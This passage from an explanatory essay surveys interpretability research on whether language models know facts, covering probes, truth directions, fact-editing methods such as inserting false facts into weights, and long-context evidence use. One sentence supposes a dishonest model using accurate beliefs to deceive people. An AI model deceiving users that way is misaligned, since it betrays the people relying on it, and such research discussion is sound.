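No one seems to have published a replication of Gekhman and colleagues' full experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026. They stopped at 9 billion weights because sampling, marking and scoring so many answers takes a lot of computation. The nearest evidence comes from two different tests. Ashuach and colleagues included Qwen3-32B, released in 2025, and found the same small advantage for its own hidden states on two of three sets of factual questions. In Villuri and colleagues' logic task, the probe's AUC was 0.964 for the smallest Qwen3 model, compared with 0.887 for the output scores. The gap almost disappeared for the version with 8 billion weights, where the figures were 0.989 and 0.980.

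If factual recall follows the same pattern, hidden knowledge in the strongest current models could be much smaller than 40 percent. It may not, because recalling who makes a bus is quite different from deciding whether a conclusion follows from premises in the prompt. Calderon and colleagues also found that even the strongest models fail to recall many facts they encode.

*LUMOS* (2026) measures how much a model retains by training a probe on one correct and one incorrect answer per question, then averaging the probe's scores for correct answers to new questions. This measure could lead to the opposite conclusion about Case 2. Gemma gets a perfect score for the Volvo B58 under Gekhman and colleagues' ranking, but the probe's scores for the two correct answers average only 0.27.

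## Changing hidden states to test whether information is used

A probe may find information in a model's hidden states that the model doesn't use, just as a dashboard light can show that an engine is running without helping it run. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers change it and see whether the output changes. They have deleted information, shifted hidden states along a direction that separates true statements from false ones, and rewritten the weights behind a single fact. The best-known experiments used models released between 2018 and 2023, so they are better evidence of what such tests can establish than of how the strongest current models work.

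### Deleting information

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, deleted grammatical information from the hidden states of BERT, the early model that fills in missing words. They first trained a linear classifier to predict a property of each word, such as whether it is a noun or a verb. Such a classifier relies on particular directions, which are weighted sums of the hidden state's numbers. For a single direction *u* of length 1, deleting it from a hidden state *h* means computing:

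*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u*) *u*

If *h* is (3, 4) and *u* is (1, 0), deleting the direction *u* from *h* leaves (0, 4), which removes the information in the first number. The researchers then trained a new classifier on the altered states, deleted its directions too, and repeated this until no classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they passed the altered states to the part of BERT that predicts words.

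Deleting many directions is likely to lower BERT's accuracy somewhat, whichever directions they are, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions. If the random deletion lowers accuracy as much, the experiment is no evidence that BERT uses the property. Before any deletion, BERT predicted 94 percent of words correctly because it could see them in this version of the test.

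| Property deleted | Accuracy of a probe for it | Accuracy of always guessing the most common label | Words right after deletion | Words right after random deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Whether a phrase starts here | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
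| Whether a phrase ends here | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could read the boundaries of phrases quite well, but deleting that information did not hurt BERT's performance. Deleting the broad part of speech lowered BERT's score by 32 points, compared with about 4 for the random deletion. Across the six properties the researchers tested, a probe's accuracy had no detectable relation to how much deleting the property lowered performance, although six is a small sample for measuring a correlation.

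A deletion that doesn't affect accuracy is weaker evidence than one that lowers it. These deletions came at the end of the network, and BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The method also removes only what a linear classifier can detect, so the same information could survive in another form. When the researchers hid the words that BERT had to predict, deleting phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one point, slightly more than the random deletion did. It is therefore too strong to conclude that BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries, though it is plainly unjustified to conclude that it does just because a probe can detect them.

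The experiment concerned grammar, but a similar one could help with Case 2. Researchers could delete the information the probe detects and then measure Gemma's self-check score for "Volvo Buses". If the score fell, but didn't change after random deletions, Gemma would have been using that information to judge the answer. Gekhman and colleagues didn't try this.

### Moving statements from false to true

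Deleting information from a model's hidden states tests whether the model needs it. Researchers can also replace the information with its opposite and check whether the model's behavior changes to match, as Li and colleagues did when they altered the Othello model's representation of the board. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) applied this method to the representation of truth in Llama 2, a family of open models.

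The researchers first looked for which hidden states to alter. They gave the model a prompt containing two statements labelled true or false, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada", which the model had to label. They then replaced the model's hidden states, one at a time, with those from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Replacing a state made a large difference to the output at the city's name, at the end of the sentence and at the end of the prompt. The effect at the end of the sentence suggests that the model gathers information about the whole statement there.

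To find a direction for truth, they took many statements about which country a city is in and averaged the hidden states separately for true and false ones:

θ = average for true statements − average for false statements

They then gave the model statements about Spanish vocabulary, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'". They added θ to the hidden states of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. If *D* is the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", the size of the effect on false statements is:

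effect = (*D* after adding θ − *D* for false statements) / (*D* for true statements − *D* for false statements)

Suppose, for example, that *D* averages −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and that adding θ raises the average for false statements to 0.4. The increase is 1.2 and the original gap was 1.6, so the effect is 1.2 / 1.6 = 0.75. An effect of 1 means that the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true statements. The table gives the results for the models with 13 and 70 billion weights.

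| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City statements and their negations, difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| The same statements, ordinary trained probe | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Likely and unlikely wording in non-factual text, difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

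The direction came from statements about cities but also worked on Spanish vocabulary, which is good evidence that the model uses something more general than facts about cities. The ordinary probe (second row) sorted the Spanish statements about as accurately as the difference of averages did, but in the smaller model its direction had much less influence on the output. Two probes can therefore be equally accurate when only one has found what the model mainly relies on.

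The third row makes it less clear what the direction represents. The direction in that row comes from text that states no facts, where the last word was either likely or unlikely, and it still moved false statements most of the way to "TRUE". Truth and probability are strongly correlated in the Spanish statements (0.95), so part of the effect may come from how familiar a sentence looks. Familiarity can't be the full explanation, because probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some sets of statements where true sentences tend to be improbable. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate truth from what people commonly believe.

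Adding a direction to a hidden state can also create an effect that doesn't occur in ordinary use. Addition therefore shows that the direction can control the output, but deletion is needed to test whether the output ordinarily depends on it. Even together, the two tests would show here only that the model uses the direction to label statements as true or false, which is a rather specialized task.

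### Rewriting one fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) scrambled a model's input for the subject of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer reliably predicted "Seattle". Then they restored one hidden state at a time to see which would bring the answer back. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, scrambling lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single middle-layer state at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. The MLP layers contributed far more to this effect than attention did.

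The researchers concluded that a middle MLP layer works like a memory in which the subject is a key and its properties are the value. To test this, they changed the weights of one layer. If *W* is the layer's second table of weights, *k* the key for the Space Needle and *v* a value that makes the model answer "Paris", the new table *W*′ has to satisfy *W*′*k* = *v*. They used:

*W*′ = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v* − *Wk*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

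Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives *Wk* + (*v* − *Wk*), which equals the required output *v*. *C*, estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises the keys that the layer usually receives, and including it keeps the change in output small for other keys.

The test set contained 7,500 false facts for GPT-2 XL. After the edit, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one in 100 percent of cases, and in 96.4 percent when the question was reworded. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, such as other buildings in Seattle, the true answer had the higher probability 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 78.1 percent before editing. Ordinary further training on the new fact also changed the answer every time, but lowered the figure for similar subjects to 40.4 percent. After an edit that made the physicist Pierre Curie a medical researcher, GPT-2 XL wrote that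 he was known for inventing the first vaccine. The edit had affected more than one sentence, but the model also generated false details about his career to fit the new fact.

Edits work in one direction only. Editing the location a model stores for the Space Needle doesn't change which landmark it associates with Seattle, and Meng and colleagues say that changing both takes two edits. This is consistent with the one-way link that probably explains Case 1.

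### What else should change when a landmark moves

Suppose that researchers edit a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A person who came to believe this would revise several other beliefs and leave the rest alone. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, turned this expectation into six criteria. Five of them apply to the tower, with these invented questions:

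| Criterion | Question after the edit | Expected answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logical consequences | Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | Italy, no longer France |
| Combining the edit with a fact about the new city | Which river runs through the city where the Eiffel Tower stands? | The Tiber, no longer the Seine |
| Reaching the edited fact from another subject | In which city is the most famous tower built by Gustave Eiffel's company? | Rome, no longer Paris |
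| Other names for the subject | Where is the Tour Eiffel? | Rome, no longer Paris |
| Unrelated properties of the subject | In which year did the Eiffel Tower open? | Still 1889 |

The sixth criterion is that when a relation allows several answers, adding a new one should leave the others unchanged. For example, if an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Tyka Nelson should remain his sister.

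Cohen and colleagues built a test with 5,000 edits and applied three popular editing methods to five language models. The methods were good at changing the fact itself but did poorly on most of the six criteria. Larger models handled the consequences better, and edits to frequently mentioned subjects led to more logical errors. Stating the new fact in the prompt without changing the weights worked best, though still far from perfectly. Later work on the problem includes *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026).

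One interpretation is that the edited model never learned the new fact and only learned to output "Rome" after certain words. Another is that the model had stored the consequences of the original fact separately. Its training text probably stated many times that the Eiffel Tower is in France, so the model could answer the question about the country without using the link to Paris, and changing that link would leave the link to France intact. On this interpretation, a model can answer a whole family of questions correctly without one stored fact behind all the answers, and the edit reveals this when the answers alone would not. Both interpretations may well be right, for different facts.

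### Finding a fact and changing it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether an edit works best where the model stores the fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they measured how much of the answer's probability came back when they restored the states at a given layer, as Meng and colleagues had done. Then they edited the fact at that layer and measured how much the edit raised the probability of the new answer.

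The two measures were essentially unrelated. At layer 6, where Meng and colleagues' method usually edits GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Many facts seemed to be in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits at layer 6 achieved 99 percent of the largest possible improvement. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the location of the fact raised this to only 94.8 percent.

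Edits at almost every layer scored above 96 percent, so there was little variation for location to explain, and much of that variation probably came from the last layer, where edits did worse. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, measures of success and models. The finding makes sense because all layers add to the same hidden state, so a strong enough addition at one layer can outweigh what another layer adds. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can control the answer, but not that the layer stored the fact before the edit.

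### Four standards for a belief

These experiments don't establish what a hidden state must do to count as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree. They look inside the model because they think its behaviour is too limited a guide. For example, researchers can pay a person for an accurate forecast, but they can't motivate a model with money.

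The first standard is *accuracy*. What researchers read from the state should mostly be true for questions where the model ought to have true beliefs, since true beliefs are supposed to help explain why it performs well. The model may still have false beliefs elsewhere. Accuracy isn't enough, because other properties can coincide with truth in the test questions. In earlier work, the two philosophers examined probes that other researchers had trained on statements without the word "not". When they added negated statements, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, even after some retraining.

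*Coherence* requires the readings to be consistent with each other. If the model strongly believes that Paris is in France, it should strongly disbelieve that Paris is not in France, and "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup". The method should also work for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can check coherence without knowing the right answers, but a coherent reading does not necessarily reflect the truth, as with Alice's opinion of the films.

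*Uniformity* means that the same method of reading works for cities, numbers and job candidates. There is some evidence against it. Marks and Tegmark studied the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 and found layers in which the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was nearly at right angles to the direction that did so for their negations. The two lined up in later layers. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this standard is partly for researchers' convenience. A model might track the truth differently for each subject, and they would then say that it has beliefs in some sense but no single representation of them.

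The last standard is *use*, which researchers test with interventions. Suppose that someone is leaving the house in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A model that represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true should recommend the umbrella. If researchers push that representation towards false and the model recommends the newspaper, the representation was guiding its advice. Use is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar, where changing a noun from plural to singular should simply change "are" to "is", because the effects of a belief also depend on the model's aims. More accurate beliefs help an honest model to inform people and a dishonest one to deceive them, so the same intervention could change their outputs in opposite ways.

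The probe that put "Volvo Buses" first does unevenly by these standards:

| Standard | The probe on Gemma's hidden states |
| --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Better at ranking answers than any output measure, though it often ranks a wrong answer first |
| Coherence | Untested for negations and combinations, and tested with only one wording of each question |
| Uniformity | Tested on the same four relations it was trained on |
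| Use | Untested |

I think *use* and a reasonable degree of *coherence* are part of belief itself, while the other two standards mostly make beliefs easier to find. A person could have beliefs that no brain scanner could read in a uniform way. The claim that behaviour is too limited also looks weaker than it did in 2024, given how well Smolin and Wilder could predict a model's decisions from its other responses. Still, an internal state that met all four standards would be stronger evidence of belief than consistent behaviour alone, because researchers could change it and observe the effects.

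### Tacit knowledge

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, uses interventions to argue for a kind of knowledge that doesn't depend on finding a belief. The idea comes from the philosopher Martin Davies, who in 1990 placed tacit knowledge between looking up an explicitly stored statement, such as "Paris is the capital of France", and merely behaving as if one followed a rule, whatever goes on inside. A system has tacit knowledge when it contains no written rule but has an internal structure that serves the same function. Davies sets three constraints on this kind of knowledge.

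The first, *semantic description*, requires the system's inputs and outputs to stand for something. A language model takes in and produces words, so Budding thinks it clearly meets this requirement.

The main constraint is *causal systematicity*. A small network that answers "Paris" to several differently worded questions about where the Eiffel Tower is might have memorised each question with its answer, or it might produce all the answers through one internal mechanism. Only a network with the shared mechanism is causally systematic with respect to the tower's location. Both kinds of network can behave identically on the questions they were trained on, but an intervention can distinguish them. Altering the shared mechanism changes every answer about the tower, while altering one memorised pair changes only that answer.

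The third constraint, *syntactic structure*, requires inputs with the same meaning to share a physical feature that triggers the shared mechanism. Davies thought neural networks fail this constraint because the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the pattern in "a cup of coffee". Budding requires only that inputs with similar meanings produce similar lists of numbers. She says the model's embedding layer, which turns each token into its first list of numbers, meets this weaker requirement.

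The embedding layer is probably the wrong layer, because a token's first list of numbers is the same whatever text surrounds it, so that layer can't represent two different phrases as having the same meaning. Meng and colleagues' keys are a better candidate. They come from a middle layer at the end of the subject's name. They vary with the preceding words, but edits made with a key averaged over 50 random openings still worked in new sentences. This is separate evidence for Budding's conclusion. How similar two inputs have to be is still unclear, since "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" are also similar in many ways.

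Budding's evidence for causal systematicity is an experiment in which Meng and colleagues made a single change to an MLP layer. The change altered the answers to reworded questions and mostly left answers about other subjects alone, as we would expect if the layer contained a shared mechanism for the fact. She calls the evidence preliminary for several reasons. Some edits didn't work when the question was reworded, and others affected unrelated answers, perhaps because the same parts of a network take part in many tasks. Hase and colleagues' results suggest that the method for locating the mechanism may pick the wrong place, and a fact may be spread over several layers. The experiments also used early models, and nobody has shown that newer ones work the same way, though Budding thinks it likely.

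Another reason for caution is that causal systematicity is always relative to a pattern of inputs, and the evidence covers a narrow one. The reworded questions kept the subject's name unchanged, edits don't carry over to reverse questions, and Cohen and colleagues found that many consequences of an edited fact stay the same. So the evidence supports a shared mechanism for questions that name the Eiffel Tower and ask where it is, but not for everything that depends on the tower's location.

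### Is tacit knowledge of a fact knowledge of it?

Budding deliberately leaves this question open. She notes two common doubts about calling such states knowledge. The first is that someone who knows that Paris is the capital of France presumably has some concept of a capital, while a speaker can follow a grammatical rule without having the concepts needed to state it. The second is that people can use a belief for many purposes, but tacit knowledge of grammar does little except help them speak. Both doubts have less force for facts in a language model because, unlike the speaker who can't state the rule, a model can usually answer a question about where the Eiffel Tower is and use that fact for several purposes.

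A more serious problem is that Davies's constraints don't require the model's answer to be true. After a successful edit, the model has a shared mechanism for answering that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, so it meets the constraints as well as it did before. But it can't know this, because the tower isn't in Rome. We could add a truth condition, but the model might still be right by luck. Suppose a researcher picks a club at random, edits a model to say that a certain band first played there, and happens to be right. The model now has a mechanism that produces the true answer however the question is worded. But according to most theories of knowledge, it doesn't know where the band first played, because the researcher's choice had no connection to the facts.

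Tacit knowledge in Davies's sense is therefore closer to belief than to knowledge. If the fact is true and the mechanism came from training on reliable text, I see little reason not to say that the model knows the fact, at least for the questions that the mechanism covers. The model in Case 1 could have tacit knowledge of where Oasis first played without having a mechanism that leads from the Boardwalk to the band. To find tacit knowledge in Case 2, researchers would have to change the part of the hidden state that the probe reads and see several of Gemma's answers about the bus change as a result.

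## When the fact is in the prompt

A model that has a fact in its prompt doesn't need to recall it from its weights, but it can still answer wrongly. In Case 3, the notice with the museum's closing time is in the prompt, and the model still answers "five". Whether a model knows what its prompt states depends on what a reader must do with a text besides having it available.

### Testimony, perception and Otto's notebook

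The most obvious comparison is with testimony, which is what philosophers call learning from what other people say or write. A museum visitor learns the closing time from a notice by understanding and believing it. Philosophers disagree about what entitles the visitor to believe it. Followers of David Hume think a reader needs independent reasons to trust the source, such as earlier notices that proved accurate. Followers of Thomas Reid think a reader may trust what other people say unless there is a reason for doubt. On either view, a visitor who understands the notice but takes it for a prank knows what it states but doesn't know when the museum closes. Similarly, a model could know what its prompt states without knowing the fact.

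A prompt is also a bit like a scene in front of someone's eyes. The program computes hidden states for every token, so it processes every sentence to some extent. But a driver can look straight at a road sign and be unable to say a moment later what the speed limit was. If reading a prompt is like perceiving, the model has to pick the fact out from its surroundings before it knows it. This makes Case 3 less puzzling, but the comparison doesn't account well for a notice that the model reads correctly and has reason to disbelieve.

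Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed a more generous standard in 1998. Their character Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to remember. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in his notebook and goes to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believes the museum is on 53rd Street even before he opens the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. They required that Otto always have the notebook with him, regularly rely on it, find the information easily, and trust it as soon as he reads it. They suggested more tentatively that he must also have written the address down because he had once accepted it.

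By this standard, a model could know the closing time before anyone asks for it. An ordinary prompt meets the condition of easy access, since attention can reach all of it. It meets the other conditions less well, because the model never accepted the notice before it appeared in the prompt, and in Case 3 the model doesn't rely on the notice when a visitor needs the answer.

Otto's notebook is a better match for assistants that store past conversations and search them when a user asks something. *MemTrace* (2026) reports that one such system found the right conversation for 279 of 300 questions but answered only 59 correctly. Across 13 systems, when the search found the right conversation, the answer was still wrong 69 to 88 percent of the time. The search may have caused some of these failures, because it can find the right conversation without passing the relevant sentence to the model.

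Testimony is probably the best comparison for an ordinary prompt, because a person can understand testimony without believing it. Experiments on long prompts mostly test an earlier step, whether the model gets the information out of the text at all.

### Finding a passage without using it

Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, studied the hidden states of models that had answered questions about long prompts wrongly. In one task, the prompt contained 100 pairs of random codes, and the model was given the first code of one pair and had to return the second. In the other, the prompt contained 30 documents and a question that only one of them answered. They placed the relevant pair or document at 11 different positions, from the start of the list to the end. For each layer, they trained a probe to predict this position from the hidden state of the prompt's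 last token. They used small models of the time, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

In the task with codes, the probe at the best layer identified the code's position almost perfectly, even when the model gave the wrong code or replied that the code wasn't there. In the task with documents, the best probe was right more often than the model, wherever the document was in the prompt. The probes needed more layers to locate an item in the middle of the prompt. The model's answers were less accurate for positions where the best probe came at a later layer.

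Lu and colleagues say their models "know but don't tell", which goes further than their evidence. The probe recovers only the relevant document's position, and a reader can know that the answer is on page 7 without knowing the answer. The probe's accuracy is also hard to compare with the model's, because the probe chooses among 11 positions while the model has to reproduce a long random code. And the researchers didn't alter the hidden states, so their experiment doesn't show whether the model uses the position information.

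Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, have better evidence that the content itself was available, because they asked models to copy it out. They put the information from ordinary test problems at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, with unrelated essays in between. When multiple-choice problems were lengthened to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B copied the information and the question without error in 970 of 1,000 cases, as well as it did with the short versions, but its accuracy at solving the problems fell by 24.2 percent. Because the model copied and solved in separate runs, the experiment shows that it could reproduce the text but not that it had done so internally when it failed to solve a problem.

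Distance alone can lower accuracy, so distracting content doesn't fully explain the drop. In another version, the researchers blocked attention to the filler, so the model used the same words as in the short version, only farther apart. Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list of 50 still fell from 97 to 47 percent when the distance grew to 30,000 tokens. Larger models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, made no mistakes on the same addition task with 30,000 blank tokens in the gap, though their accuracy fell a little on some other tasks.

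Du and colleagues also improved accuracy by having the model copy out the relevant text, then giving it a new prompt with only the copy and the question. When the original prompt contained about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5 to 66.7 percent. The model could already find the information in the long prompt, but it often failed to calculate with it across so much text.

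### Measuring how much of a prompt a model uses

A wrong answer to a long prompt doesn't prove that the model ignored a fact, because the model might have failed with the relevant sentence alone. A right answer doesn't prove that it used the fact either, since the answer may have come from the weights. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, deals with both problems by asking the same question with no evidence, with only the relevant evidence, and with the full prompt. The share of the possible benefit that the model gets from the full prompt is:

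*R* = (*S*(full prompt) − *S*(no evidence)) / (*S*(evidence alone) − *S*(no evidence))

Here *S* is the model's score in each condition. Suppose two models score 0.6 with the full prompt and 0.9 with the evidence alone. If one scores 0.1 without evidence and the other scores 0.5, the first recovers 0.5 / 0.8, or about 63 percent of the benefit, and the second recovers 0.1 / 0.4, or 25 percent. A model that answers "four" when the prompt contains only the notice, but "five" when the notice is one of many documents, recovers nothing. The measure has no meaning if the evidence alone doesn't improve the score.

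Xia found that, in artificial tasks, five open models recovered less of the benefit when the evidence was part of a long text. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) measured the effect of length with a more natural text. They inserted invented facts about fictional characters into Balzac's novels, so the weights could not supply the answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each model's maximum length, averaged over different positions of the facts.

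| Model | Tokens in the prompt | Stating an inserted fact | Drawing a conclusion from inserted facts | Stating a fact, when told not to make things up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 99 | 98 | 97 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 128,000 | 99 | 92 | 97 |
| GPT-5 mini | 272,000 | 89 | 88 | 72 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175,000 | 68 | 48 | 67 |

The models differ so much that no general statement about long prompts fits all of them. The last column shows how instructions can affect a test of knowledge. The researchers told the models to admit ignorance if the answer wasn't in the text, and GPT-5 mini then often answered that it didn't know facts that were there. Without that instruction, it could state many of them. A test with only that instruction would have underestimated what the model could get from its prompt.

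Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, tested newer models by placing a school mathematics problem either at the end of a prompt or in the middle, surrounded by other problems with solutions. In prompts of 64,000 tokens, moving the problem to the middle lowered the accuracy of Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash from 96 to 8 percent. The accuracy of its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, fell only from 100 to 68 percent, and that of three other recent models hardly changed. But when the surrounding problems had no solutions, the move lowered the accuracy of all four recent models by 16 to 56 percentage points. Each figure comes from only 50 problems, so small differences mean little.

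Many of these errors were answers to the wrong question. In the five older models, 76 percent of the wrong answers to a problem in the middle matched the solution to one of the surrounding problems. When the researchers repeated the problem at the end of an 8,000-token prompt, accuracy returned to within four points of normal in all nine models. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models misidentify the question than that they lose facts, though the two failures are easy to confuse in practice.

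*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested three of the strongest models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, mostly with 128,000 tokens. They did well on several of the basic tasks but much worse as the tasks got harder. So when a current model fails to use a fact in its prompt, the cause is less often length alone and more often what the model has to do with the fact.

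### "Paris is in England"

In Case 3, even if the prompt is short, the notice conflicts with an older closing time in the weights. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) studied what determines whether a model follows its prompt or its weights in such conflicts. They used prompts containing false statements. In a typical prompt, they stated that Paris is in England, told the model either to ignore this or to rely on it alone, and asked where Paris is. The model passed only if it answered "France" when told to ignore the statement and "England" when told to rely on it. After further training on the task, Llama 3.1 8B passed 95 percent of the time.

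The researchers then copied the outputs of some attention layers from a run with one instruction into a run with the other. Copying those from layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer. The answer became likely only around layer 24, so the model seems to select a source before it retrieves the source's content.

At layer 16, they found a single direction *u* that controls the choice. They replaced the hidden state *h* of the prompt's last token with:

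*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u*) *u* + *c* *u*

The first two terms delete the direction, as in the experiments on BERT, and the last adds back a fixed amount of it. With *c* = 6 the model answered from the prompt, and with *c* = −6 it answered from its weights. Without the written instruction in the prompt, the model still got both answers right 83 percent of the time. The same direction worked 73 percent of the time in the ordinary chat version of Llama, which had no training on the task. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B have similar directions.

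So a false statement in the prompt doesn't make "France" unavailable, since changing one component of one hidden state brings the answer back while the statement is still there. It is less certain that models ordinarily use this direction to choose a source, but versions of Llama that did better on the task also separated the two instructions more widely along it, with a correlation of 0.908, which suggests that they do. The same intervention would be a good test for Case 3. If setting *c* to 6 made the model answer "four", then the notice's closing time was available to it and it had been answering from its weights instead.

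### Which source did the answer come from?

If a model answers "four", the answer may have come from the notice or from the weights. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes to distinguish these two sources. They first checked whether a model could produce a name from a Wikipedia passage without seeing the passage. If it could, they removed the name from the passage so that only the weights could supply it; otherwise, they left the name in. Probes on three small models distinguished the two kinds of answer with a score of up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers that saw only the text scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording of the passages contained some clues to the source, but not nearly enough to explain the probes' score.

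When a fact is in both the prompt and the weights, it is harder to tell which one an answer came from. The probe classed 87.1 percent of answers about such facts as coming from the prompt. When the passage in the prompt was irrelevant, it classed 92 percent of answers as coming from the weights, so it wasn't just detecting that a passage was present. But the probe was trained on answers with only one possible source, and nothing independent confirms its classifications when there are two. Brink and colleagues also cite Zhao and colleagues, who found that the signals from the prompt and the weights are present at the same time and travel through the model by largely separate routes. Some answers may therefore come from both.

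Another method is to remove part of the prompt and see whether the answer changes. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, explain why this can fail. If the weights also contain the closing time, the model answers "four" with or without the notice, so the notice gets a score near zero, as an irrelevant passage would. They tested four methods that score passages by their influence on the answer, and concluded that none could distinguish between the prompt and the weights as the source.

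Where the answer comes from matters most for knowledge when either the weights or the prompt is a bad source. Suppose the weights contain the right closing time, learned from reliable pages, but the prompt contains the notice of the other city's museum, which also closes at four. The model may well know the closing time if its answer comes from the weights, but it is right by luck if the answer comes from the notice. If both contribute, the model can arguably still know the closing time on Dretske's theory, because good information sustains its belief even though bad information also supports it.

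### Knowledge lost, defeated or kept

Suppose a model normally answers "France" when asked which country Paris is in, but answers "England" when the prompt states that Paris is in England. The fact that Paris is in France is still in its weights. But the model may have stopped believing it for the rest of the conversation, or it may still believe it and be answering from the text, as a pupil does in a reading test.

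If the belief has changed, we can ask whether there was a good reason. Philosophers say that evidence defeats someone's knowledge when it gives them good reason for doubt, as the false report of a printing error in the museum's notice did. An unsupported sentence saying that Paris is in England surely doesn't give such a reason, because a sensible reader would reject it. A model that believed the sentence would lose its knowledge without good reason.

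A single answer can't distinguish these possibilities, but further questions might. If the model has kept its belief, it should still tell a traveller that Paris uses the euro, and it should answer "France" when someone asks where Paris really is. If its advice changes along with its answer, the belief has probably changed too. A tester could then add that the statement about England comes from a novel. If the model changed its belief because of the evidence, it should now change it back.

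Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, offer a way to look for the belief in the hidden states. They build on a theory by the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, who holds that a belief should remain probable given anything that the believer doesn't reject. In their example, a model is as confident that Oslo is in Norway as that Paris is in France, but it also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is then more fragile. They define the stability of a belief *P* as:

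γ(*P*) = number of statements *x* for which Pr(*P* | *x*) > *t* / number of all statements *x*

The statements *x* are the other statements on the same subject that the model believes or is undecided about. The threshold *t* is the lowest probability of any statement the model believes. A probe estimates the probability of *P* given *x* from the hidden states for the sentence "Given *x*, *P*". The stability of *P* is the fraction of the statements *x* for which this probability stays above *t*. Average stability was typically 0.88 for beliefs about where cities are and 0.71 for beliefs about what drugs treat.

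The researchers then paired beliefs that were equally probable but differed in stability, and challenged the model's answer three times, as a user who disagrees might. They tested 12 models on three subjects, and in 30 of the 36 combinations, the model's confidence moved more on average for the less stable beliefs. The evidence for each combination is rather weak, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference was entirely on the expected side of zero in only 11, and entirely on the other side in one.

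The measure doesn't directly apply to a false prompt. A model that believes Paris is in France normally rejects the claim that it is in England, so this claim isn't among the statements *x*. But a researcher could use it as *x* anyway. If the model answered "England" while the estimated probability of "Paris is in France" stayed above the threshold, it would seem to have kept its belief and followed the text. If the probability fell below the threshold, the model would seem to have lost the belief, although the researcher couldn't tell from the probability whether it had a good reason. A stable belief can also be false, as when a model still believes that the museum closes at five with the new notice in its prompt.

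### Combining two facts

Suppose someone asks which river runs through the city where a certain museum stands. If both facts are in the weights, the model has to recall the city and then use it to recall the river. If it answers without thinking first, it has to do both in one pass through its layers, and it may recall the city too late for the layers that would supply the river. If both facts are in the prompt, attention can find them there. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili mention a "two-hop curse", which is what Balesni and colleagues in 2024 called models' failure to combine facts they had learned separately.

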